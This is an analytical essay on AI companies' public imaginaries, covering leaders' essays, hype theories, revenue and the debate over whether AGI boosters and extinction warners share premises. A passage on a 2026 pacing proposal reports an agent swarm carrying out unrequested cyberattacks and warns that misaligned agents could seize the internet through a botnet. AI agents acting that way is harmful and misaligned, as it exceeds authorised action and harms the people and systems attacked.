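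Altman and Amodei both left more room for choice than Barkett suggests. Barkett objects that Altman's three-word summary of recent progress, "deep learning worked", leaves out the people who decided to pay for the work. But Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, a page of notes on Altman's essay, quotes a longer version in which Altman adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it", which mentions the spending but not whose money it was. Barkett also treats Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", which refers to the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War, as a forecast of permanent victory. But Amodei called it an optimistic outcome that would be "very difficult to achieve", and wrote in the same part of his essay that the triumph of liberal democracy was perhaps not even likely. Better evidence for Barkett's claim comes near the start of that essay, where Amodei writes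 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything.

Qualified acknowledgement is the habit of admitting a problem and then continuing as before. Altman mentioned job losses and added, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do." He compared worried workers to lamplighters, whose trade nobody now misses. Amodei lists five limits on even a brilliant AI, including slow laboratory experiments, a lack of data and the legal requirements for clinical trials. He still guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and says he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of a thousand. Barkett objects that these figures look like the result of a calculation, though no model produced them.

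He is right about the figures, but he also claims that the concessions make no difference at all. He offers a sensible test, which is whether an admission of doubt narrows the author's later claims. Amodei passes it in several places. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, citing the five limits. He is less confident that AI will end poverty than that it will advance medicine, and he sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour democracy and peace.

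Implicit indispensability means that an essay makes a company seem necessary to a good future without presenting it as a business. Amodei ends his essay, "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real." Barkett says that "we" in both essays sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company. He doesn't quote Altman on this point, but elsewhere he discusses Altman's remark that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and make computer chips from it, which credits the achievement to the whole species. Neither Altman nor Amodei names anyone else who might build the technology. Both also dwell on the sick and the poor, which presses critics to explain why those people should wait.

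Some details are wrong here too. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, but there are at least three. He also says that neither essay mentions the commercial dynamics of AGI, but Amodei attributes AI's development to "powerful market forces" and says that spending too much time "talking your book" (traders' slang for promoting what you own) is bad for the soul. Business interests still get very little space in the ten-thousand-word essay, so the error weakens Barkett's point but doesn't refute it.

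### How much can two essays show?

Barkett argues that the four operations reflect the two companies' positions more than their leaders' personalities. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and differ in culture and attitude to risk, so he would expect their leaders to describe the future differently. He concludes that something about being a leading AI company encourages its leader to write this kind of essay.

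The two essays are less independent than that argument requires. Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and he published his essay only weeks after Altman's. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. He adds that competitors in a new field can all gain by telling the same story.

Another problem is that Barkett compares the essays only with each other. The head of a drug company writing about the end of cancer might also disclaim hype, describe a long march of progress, pass quickly over the side effects and imply that the company was essential. If so, the four operations would be common to chief executives' essays in general. Barkett comes close to saying this when he writes that the genre's own logic requires a utopian forecast whatever the author's misgivings. His answer is that no other company combines a frontier position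 with the same public emphasis on safety and policy. That limits his claim to two companies and leaves no third case that could prove it wrong.

Barkett acknowledges that he does not study readers. He describes the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary, or an "imaginary-in-formation", not as proof that the public accepted one.

Barkett also discusses a simpler explanation, that companies that need a great deal of capital and whose business depends on future laws routinely send signals to investors and regulators. Talk of inevitability supports the company's valuation, and talk of curing disease makes hostile regulation less likely. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, read Altman's essay partly as a message to interested investors about his business. Barkett replies that this explanation is true but incomplete, because it takes the companies' interests as given. In his view, a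 chief executive who writes such an essay helps create his own role as the trusted guardian of humanity's technological future, and only afterwards has an interest in defending that role.

If the essays are signals, their content should change when a company needs money or faces a new law. If they create authority, officials and journalists who read them should then defer more to the leaders who wrote them. Two essays published a few weeks apart cannot show either pattern.

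### What people posted when Altman lost his job

Some evidence about a wider audience comes from the response to OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, ten months before the essays. OpenAI rehired him within five days, and many people in and around the technology industry posted about the episode. For *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X.

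Stanusch and Rogers found the LinkedIn posts by searching for Altman's name. For X, they searched Google for phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI harms", listed 101 organisations from the results, and looked for the accounts of up to three people at each. Only about 280 of the posts on X mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They then mapped which hashtags appeared together on LinkedIn and who reposted whom on X. They read a small sample from each cluster, noted the people and issues that recurred, and grouped these into imaginaries.

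Three themes stood out on LinkedIn. The researchers used "longtermism" for posts warning that a coming AGI would wipe people out unless they aligned it with human values. Many of these included speculation about an unreleased OpenAI algorithm known as "Q". "Techno-hagiography", named after the writing of saints' lives, covers posts that portrayed Altman as a lone genius and a returning hero. One of them, in the researchers' paraphrase, called him a "Tech Hercules". "Regulatory ambivalence" covers posts whose writers agreed that AI needed rules but doubted that governments were competent to write them, and often wanted the technology industry to govern itself.

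According to Stanusch and Rogers, these imaginaries help the industry handle criticism. In what they call "premediation", people talk about a future event as if it were already happening, so that present problems look minor. In "preclusion", people admit that a problem exists but present the industry as best qualified to solve it. Preclusion is close to Barkett's qualified acknowledgement, though here the people doing it were mostly not chief executives. Posts on X were more critical. Some called for urgent government regulation, and others attacked racism in the industry and the dominance of white men at its top. The researchers conclude that the industry's monopoly of the future "is not (yet) complete".

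The study shows that ideas found in the 2024 essays were already circulating well beyond the companies' leaders. It is weaker evidence of the AI industry's aims, because anyone can post on LinkedIn and many of the posts advertised courses, job candidates or cryptocurrency. A search for Altman's name in the weeks after his return was also bound to turn up admirers. Stanusch and Rogers acknowledge that their list of accounts is skewed towards managers and the English-speaking world, and that different starting points could have produced different data. They found nothing on the environment or on AI's effects on labour, which they attribute to the moment they chose to study.

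### A chief executive asks for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors. He also cited an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

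Barkett expected the pattern he found to persist even as companies changed their leaders and messages, so this essay is a useful test. Some of the four operations fit the essay better than others.

Amodei still treats his own company as an exception. He mentions that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials or rules that should restrain them. He then says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". He also repeats his forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

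Amodei has, however, reversed his use of qualified acknowledgement. In 2024 he raised risks and then returned to the benefits, but in 2026 he began with the benefits and based his recommendations on the risks. An admission of risk that leads a company to ask for limits on its own main activity easily passes Barkett's test.

Amodei seems to regard the arrival of AI as more or less settled but its speed as open. A call to slow down assumes that people can decide how fast AI develops. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he criticises people who imagine that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Yet he also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*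 (2026) quotes a January essay in which he described humanity's coming rite of passage as "both turbulent and inevitable". He does say, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Of Barkett's four operations, indispensability has grown stronger and become explicit. Barkett thought the 2024 essays worked by keeping the business out of sight, but two years later, in essays mostly about danger, Amodei writes openly about competitors, revenue and his company's commercial lead. He argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer because rivals copy its good practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top", and that this works better if Anthropic is ahead. Anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to want Anthropic to win customers. Amodei is one of the two men whose 2024 essays Barkett studied, so his later essays don't show how the heads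 of other AI companies write.

Many readers saw the proposal as a bid for commercial advantage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argued that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily and a start-up cannot. It also noted that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products took on more work. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei gave as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine it has received funds from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, who is Amodei's sister. The timing also looked convenient because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

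Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* answered this kind of suspicion in June, when Anthropic made an earlier appeal for regulation. It accepted that rules often favour established companies, but pointed to Anthropic's long record of concern about safety and argued that the message was good marketing because it was sincere. The best AI researchers are scarce, and many would rather work for a company that invites scrutiny. Amodei similarly says that when candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. If this is accurate, warnings about AI help Anthropic hire the people who build its products, whatever its motives.

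Evidence of sacrifice would help to show how much of this is strategy, but there is only a little. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes his statement that Anthropic delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is a meaningful delay in a fast-moving industry, but the claim comes from the company. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This supports his critics, because a leading company keeps its lead if everyone slows down together. Their argument about start-ups is weaker. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei asks for regulation of "all US frontier AI companies", so the rules would apply to Anthropic immediately and to a small company only once it had caught up.

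### Promises too distant to check

A company can raise money on a vision long before it delivers any of it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, tries to explain how AGI companies have kept doing this for so long. Ordinary hype fades quickly because it depends on the feeling that an opportunity is about to close. "Deep hype" is about a transformation of civilisation at some vague point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now.

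Altman's essay predicts superintelligence without setting a deadline. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes his statement that it may arrive "in a few thousand days (!); it may take longer". Two thousand days from the date of the essay would be March 2030, and five thousand would be the middle of 2038. Even if superintelligence had not arrived by then, the prediction would not have failed, because Altman allowed that it might take longer. A company that promises superintelligence on these terms never reaches a date on which it must explain a delay, as it would if it had promised a product by Christmas.

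Belsunces Gonçalves lists uncertainties about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come, what it will be worth, and how it will affect government, the economy, relations between countries and human survival. He argues that this uncertainty attracts investors, because a vague promise can mean different things to different people. One investor may picture an automated office and another a cure for cancer, and both can back the same company. A company can also survive failure more easily when its promise is vague. A drug company that promises a new insulin can't keep making that promise if the insulin doesn't work, but the leaders of an AI company whose chatbot disappoints can say that AGI will come from agents or robots.

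People still need something definite to picture, and in his account "sociotechnical fictions" supply it. These are imagined things, presented as scenarios, prototypes and metaphors, and they are much easier to produce than facts. The public takes them more seriously than a novel because they come from scientists and engineers. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his summary of what powerful AI would amount to, would be a good example.

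Venture capitalists buy stakes in young, unprofitable companies hoping that a few will grow enormously, so they have reason to prefer a small chance of a vast market to a good chance of a modest one. Belsunces Gonçalves says they speculate in four ways: they imagine future industries, accept financial losses while they wait, bet on technology that does not exist yet, and back projects presented as protecting humanity's future. This last, ethical form of speculation lets them describe a risky investment as a duty. The investment then makes the company's vision more credible, attracts press coverage, and makes other investors fear missing out, so the company can make a larger promise and ask for more money.

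Belsunces Gonçalves's argument that vague promises brought in money is plausible but theoretical. He works from the public statements of AGI's promoters, which can show that the promises were vague. Showing that the vagueness attracted the money would take evidence from investors, such as memos explaining their decisions. He also presents AGI as part of a political programme in which democratic regulation is considered obsolete. That describes some investors well but is hard to apply to Amodei. According to Hot Air, his November proposals would let the government block the release of a dangerous model and even its use inside the company that built it.

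Some of the promises and warnings come with dates. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026", though he added that it might take much longer. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Security researchers should have a fair idea by the autumn of 2027 whether any AI system could do that. The word "could" gives Amodei some latitude, but much less than Altman has with his forecast of a few thousand days.

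### What sales can and cannot explain

Deep hype is a theory about money that arrives before there is much to sell, but AI companies now sell a great deal. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported that OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and annualised revenue is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year at its recent rate, so these figures are less reliable than audited accounts. Even so, they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that AI companies sell a great deal. A business that pays for an AI system every month can see whether it does useful work and can cancel if it doesn't.

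Sales on this scale are hard to explain as speculation about a distant future. Some customers probably buy AI because they fear falling behind, one of the effects that Belsunces Gonçalves attributes to hype. A company may try a product out of fear, but fear is a poor explanation for renewing the contract year after year if the product is useless.

Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, puts Anthropic's value when it sold shares to the public in November at roughly $1.5 trillion. That is about 23 times its reported annualised revenue in July, or somewhat less if sales had grown by November. Townhall estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026, and says that neither company has ever made an annual profit. Both articles are hostile commentary, so their figures deserve some caution.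 If they are roughly right, investors in November were paying mostly for revenue and profit that Anthropic had not yet earned, and a vision of the future can affect how much they expect it to earn.

However, investors can expect an AI company to grow without expecting AGI. An investor might think Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion because millions more office workers will use its present products, and have no opinion about superintelligence. High sales don't confirm the vision either. A law firm that pays for help with contracts can learn from using the software that it is good at contracts, but not whether AI will double the human lifespan.

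Much of the investment also comes from sources other than venture capital. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' planned spending on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. They can pay for much of this from the profits of their existing businesses, so they do not need to keep new investors excited the way a start-up does. Their managers may still believe in AGI, or fear that a rival will get there first, but the loop that Belsunces Gonçalves describes would have to work differently for them.

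Anthropic's move to the stock market makes his theory easier to test. A listed company in the United States must publish quarterly results, so investors can compare its short-term promises with what it earned. If Anthropic's sales disappointed for several years but its share price held up because shareholders were still waiting for AGI, deep hype would be a good explanation. If the price followed the sales, Anthropic would look much more like an ordinary technology company with an unusually ambitious chief executive.

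## What do those who promise abundance and those who warn of extinction have in common?

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, researchers and company leaders signed two public warnings about advanced AI. A group of well-known critics replied to the first within days. Their reply already contained most of the claim that people who promise abundance from AGI and people who warn of extinction start from the same premises. The two groups do share some beliefs. But the claim is mostly wrong about the belief critics mention most often, that AGI is inevitable, because many of those who warn of extinction want governments to ban it.

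### Two warnings and a reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wrote, governments should impose a moratorium. They warned that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, not even their creators, could understand or reliably control. They also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs and perhaps one day replace humanity. The letter, which eventually drew 31,810 signatures, ends more cheerfully, with a "long AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have while society adapts.

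The letter's list of supporting research began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. Gebru wrote the paper with the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and others, and they did not welcome the citation.

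Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors replied to the letter on 31 March, in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. They objected to the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype", and warned against distraction by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI systems were already doing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of digital minds let companies escape blame: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They rejected the idea that the race to build larger systems was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". In their view, companies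 had chosen it for profit, and regulation could change their choices.

Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

The reply was a little unfair. The letter's signatories first asked whether to let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", which is close to the reply's complaint about synthetic media. They also wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, and asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI. But they did not mention the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies, or the artists whose work the companies had used without permission.

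The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence published on 30 May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and said that governments also needed to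 confront the threat to human existence.

The company leaders who signed the statement were building the technology they warned about, and journalists were immediately suspicious. That day, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### The argument in five premises

Critics seldom set out the shared-framing claim step by step. Put together from the writings of several of them, it runs as follows.

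1. AGI is a single threshold, which AI systems will at some point cross.
2. The threshold is near.
3. Crossing it will decide the future of civilisation.
4. The technology advances by a logic of its own, so people can prepare for AGI but cannot refuse it.
5. The people who build AI understand it best.

On this account, boosters and those who warn of extinction accept all five premises and disagree only about whether the result will be good. A debate between them therefore leaves out people who doubt a premise, as well as questions such as whether anyone should build AGI at all.

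Different critics stress different premises. The podcast Voices of VR summarizes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as saying that both sides assume AI is "all-powerful and completely inevitable". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* focuses on the claim that AGI is near, and argues that the promise of AGI "just over the horizon" skews debates about how AI is affecting society today. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service of someone else's faith. He says that people who expect AGI have shaped the vocabulary of AI policy, and that anyone who questions it there sounds unhelpful or "political".

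Unlike most of the critics, Salvaggio defends the motives of the people he criticises. He describes those who work on AI risk as well-meaning professionals, not "cynics and frauds". He objects to their language because officials who keep hearing that today's systems are six to ten years from superhuman intelligence may trust those systems with decisions the systems are too unreliable to make.

### Criti-hype and *The AI Con*

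In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the seller's claims. Such criticism depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. If a salesman says his software can read minds, and a critic answers that mind-reading software would be terrible, both have told the public that the software works.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, applies the idea to software sold as an emotion detector. Campaigners who attack such software in one setting for being so powerful leave people unprotected in others, such as hiring, and strengthen the manufacturers' claim that it can assess emotions at all. The paper borrows the historian David Brock's distinction between "wishful worries", which are problems it would be nice to have, and the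 "actual agonies" of the present.

Three weeks after the extinction statement, Vinsel appeared on an episode of VICE's podcast *CYBER* (2023) titled "Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all". He has since made the same criticism of his own side. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who publicly deplore technology's harms often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now.

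Criti-hype is a mistake only if the seller's claim is false. People who campaigned against the hydrogen bomb agreed with its designers that it would explode, but their warnings weren't advertising. Critics who warn about the power of an emotion detector that can't detect emotions, however, are repeating a false claim. Before calling a warning about AGI criti-hype, a critic has to show that AI systems lack the power in question and are unlikely to acquire it.

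Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) is the best-known statement of the view that boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin. They open with a meeting that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. He asked everyone present for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their estimates of the probability that AI would end in disaster or in something wonderful. The answers for doom ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say that such figures come from fantasy, not data. They suspect that powerful people like the exercise because it lets them imagine themselves as heroes saving humanity while they ignore threats to actual people, such as Detroit residents whom the police arrested after a faulty face match.

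A range from 0 to 90 percent suggests that the people in the room had no agreed method. When informed people disagree that much about a danger, the usual conclusion is that nobody knows how large it is, not that it is zero.

Bender and Hanna also ask why people who spend so much on building AGI warn about it so often. In an extract from their book, *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, they answer that claims about consciousness and sentience are "a tactic to sell you on AI". They describe a small world in which researchers move between a few large companies and the start-ups those companies fund. Venture investors put $41.5 billion into generative AI firms in 2023, and a story about machines that are about to become conscious helps a firm stand out.

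This is only part of the answer. Sentience may well help to sell a chatbot, but the best-known arguments about extinction do not depend on it. Bostrom's paperclip maker is dangerous because it is capable and has a bad goal, whether or not it feels anything.

Bender and Hanna also write, in a passage that Eye magazine quotes, that people who cared about humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, and that instead there is "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" which consume more and more energy. This is a fair criticism of companies that warn about AI and keep building it. It doesn't apply to the people who signed the pause letter in good faith, since they asked for a halt to training larger models.

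### Three manifestos compared

Readers can test part of the claim that the two camps share a framing by comparing their texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, chose one text from each of three groups. "The Problem", by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, represents people who warn of extinction. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists. DAIR's research philosophy represents scholars who concentrate on present harms.

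They analyzed each text on the same four dimensions: what the future society looks like, who wins and loses and which values come first, whether AI continues the history of technology or breaks with it, and how much people can change its course.

| | MIRI, "The Problem" (2025) | Andreessen's manifesto (2023) | DAIR's research philosophy (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence with the wrong goals disempowers or kills everyone, unless states halt it or control it strictly | Growing intelligence and energy bring abundance, perhaps even among the stars | Technology serves marginalised communities, who can refuse systems that harm them |
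| Social order and values | Survival comes first. Whoever controls superintelligence gains briefly, and then everyone loses | Ambition and markets come first. Entrepreneurs lead, and regulators get in the way | Care and solidarity come first. Communities help to design research and receive pay for it |
| Science and technology | Capable of great progress, but AI may take invention out of human hands | The solution to every material problem | Always political, and sometimes best left unbuilt |
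| Determinism or choice | Catastrophe is close to certain without a global "off switch" | Free markets lead to prosperity, and other routes fail | AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist |

On the first three dimensions, the texts share little beyond the belief that AI will change a great deal. MIRI complains that laboratories do not treat the danger "in an effective and serious way". Andreessen regards that kind of worry as an attack on progress and calls his critics Luddites and communists. DAIR wants research that starts from what communities need, rather than more speed or a global off switch.

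Oldenburg and Papyshev found the real convergence on the fourth dimension. All three texts, they argue, share a "deterministic framing" in which the future is fixed unless people take the one radical step each text recommends. For MIRI the step is a worldwide halt, for Andreessen it is freedom from regulation, and for DAIR it is a transfer of power to grassroots groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend judging policies by their practical results instead.

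The finding about DAIR means that critics have an imaginary of their own. DAIR's text describes a desirable society and the kind of research that would support it, as Jasanoff's definition requires. But fewer institutions have built DAIR's vision into their budgets and rules than have adopted Andreessen's or even MIRI's, so "vanguard vision" may be a better term. Oldenburg and Papyshev also detect fatalism in it, because DAIR believes that research funding and institutions will steer AI towards existing hierarchies unless people organise against them. Critics who say that boosters and doomers both foreclose the future should expect others to ask whether the critics' own accounts do so too.

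The charge of fatalism is too strong for all three texts, however. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill him unless he takes antibiotics is making a conditional prediction so that he will act. MIRI's and DAIR's predictions have the same form. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for action, yet they describe its account as "explicitly fatalistic". Elsewhere they write that critical scholarship suggests that governing AI is futile. Critical scholars would be unlikely to spend years arguing for regulation if they believed that, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves go on to say that these scholars favour regulation and have influenced the European Union's AI Act.

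The study's design also limits what it can show. It uses one text to represent each group, so one rich investor, Andreessen, represents everyone who wants to accelerate AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot. But they also set out to examine how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", so they had assumed some determinism before they began reading. Adding a fourth text that treated the future as open would have let them test whether their questions could distinguish it from deterministic texts.

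### Hidden assumptions in 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI to identify the assumptions in them. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly journals, in September 2024 and found 233 items. After they removed duplicates and papers that mentioned existential risk only in passing, 81 remained. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

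Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, as a rival that overtakes them at chess, then Go, then everything else. A considerable share also define dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or free will. These papers tend to present machine consciousness as inevitable, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades whether more computation could produce it. When they discuss such qualities, they often shift from AI to AGI without clearly defining either. Bareis and colleagues conclude that AGI in these papers is better understood as "a mindset" than as a theory.

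Probability calculations are very common. One paper estimates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Another proposes 5 percent as a limit for acceptable risk. Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers like these make authors look like experts who can compute the future, and put pressure on readers to act.

Their most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which AI depends. They treat AI's progress as if it needed no funding. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that hardware limits and falling research productivity could prevent runaway growth in intelligence. Another author, Leggett, writes that people have already created a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals better than any human could, and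 have given it the single goal of a return on capital.

The omission is good evidence that academic writers on extinction often describe technology as if it developed by itself. It is harder to say how often, because Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts. Their sample, which stops in 2024, also excludes the blogs, books and commentaries that they say dominate this debate, so the papers they read may not contain the strongest arguments.

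Bareis and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that extinction scenarios are "wishful-worries" more than plausible futures. A step missing from an argument may still be true. For example, the papers failed to explain who would pay for ever larger AI systems, but the biggest technology companies have since planned to pay for them.

### Replies from those who warn

People who warn of extinction can accept that they share premises with boosters and still ask why this counts against them, since those premises may be true. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile blog review, makes this objection to Bender and Hanna. It says they describe language models as programs that predict the next word and ignore the abilities models gain from later training by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. If the review is right about those abilities, the shared premise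 about AI's power is at least partly correct, and the two camps are just disagreeing about something real.

People who agree on a fact need not have the same interests. A mining company and the villagers in its way may both believe that there is gold under the village. This shared belief is the reason for their conflict, and the villagers do not help the company by stating it. Someone who told them to stop "hyping" the deposit would have misunderstood their position.

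The comparison fits the campaign for a ban fairly well. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere because they think it would kill everyone, whichever company built it. The Future of Life Institute has moved in the same direction since 2023. In a 2025 statement, which more than 134,000 people have signed, it called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would let AI companies keep the products they already sell, but it would end the project that many of them exist to pursue and have raised much of their money for, so they have no obvious reason to pay for the campaign as advertising.

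A critic can answer that even a well-intentioned campaign for a ban may persuade investors that AI is immensely powerful and therefore worth investing in. This is the most defensible form of the criti-hype charge because it accuses nobody of lying. To support it, someone would have to ask investors whether warnings of extinction had made them keener to invest, since the warnings might just as easily have made them worry that governments would listen.

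Many of those who warn of extinction have no job at an AI company to protect. The signatories of the extinction statement include the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament official. Others have left AI companies. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, mentions Hinton, formerly of Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It also describes Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

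Critics have partly explained this. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wrote that many academics in the field depend on money from Silicon Valley, and the Musk Foundation's support for the Future of Life Institute is a fair reason to examine what the institute says. But funding doesn't explain why people give up well-paid positions to issue warnings, or why a climate scientist would want to flatter OpenAI.

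The suspicion that warnings about AI are self-interested is most plausible when the person giving the warning is also building AI. New Humanist describes a habit among AI leaders of believing that their own superintelligence will save humanity and their rivals' will destroy it. In 2016 Musk accused Google DeepMind of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and he now says people can trust his own company, xAI, to build superintelligence. When someone in that position warns about AI in general, the warning is also an argument for their own company.

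Critics who merge the two groups sometimes misattribute beliefs. Bender and Hanna write that Andreessen thinks AGI, "done poorly, could spell the end of humanity". But according to Texas Public Radio, he wrote in 2023 that fears of existential risk were overblown, and in his manifesto he treats people who voice them as enemies. Bareis and colleagues likewise credit Andreessen and Peter Thiel, another technology investor, with helping to bring the agenda of existential risk into American policymaking. Both men have used their influence to oppose the people who warn of extinction, and New Humanist describes Thiel as one of the first to warn that fear would lead to too much regulation of AI.

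### Which premises do the two sides share?

The belief that AGI would decide the future of civilisation is the most clearly shared of the five. MIRI expects extinction and Andreessen expects unlimited abundance, while the pause letter describes a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth". Bostrom holds both expectations. He told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock", through which every path to a really great future must eventually pass. Someone who thinks AI will matter about as much as electricity disagrees with all of them, and that view is left out when the argument is only between them.

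The two sides agree less on whether AGI is a single threshold. MIRI describes a point beyond which people could no longer regain control, and Bostrom's image of an unlocking also suggests a threshold. Andreessen, by contrast, imagines machines multiplying human intelligence through steady, incremental progress, with no decisive moment. The pause letter drew its line at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and Mitchell complained to Reuters that it was unclear what this meant. Her objection is a good one for anyone writing a law, but it is stronger evidence that the threshold's location is vague than that the two sides both believe in one.

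Many of the most prominent voices on both sides expect AGI soon, and Salvaggio reports hearing the same six to ten years over and over. The academic papers are much more divided. Several of those that Bareis and colleagues reviewed cite a survey in which experts gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. One predicts that humanity will permanently lose power by 2100 at the latest, another puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 percent, and Yudkowsky has argued that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. The case for precaution doesn't depend on an early date, because someone who thought AGI was forty years away, and that making it safe would take fifty, would want to start now.

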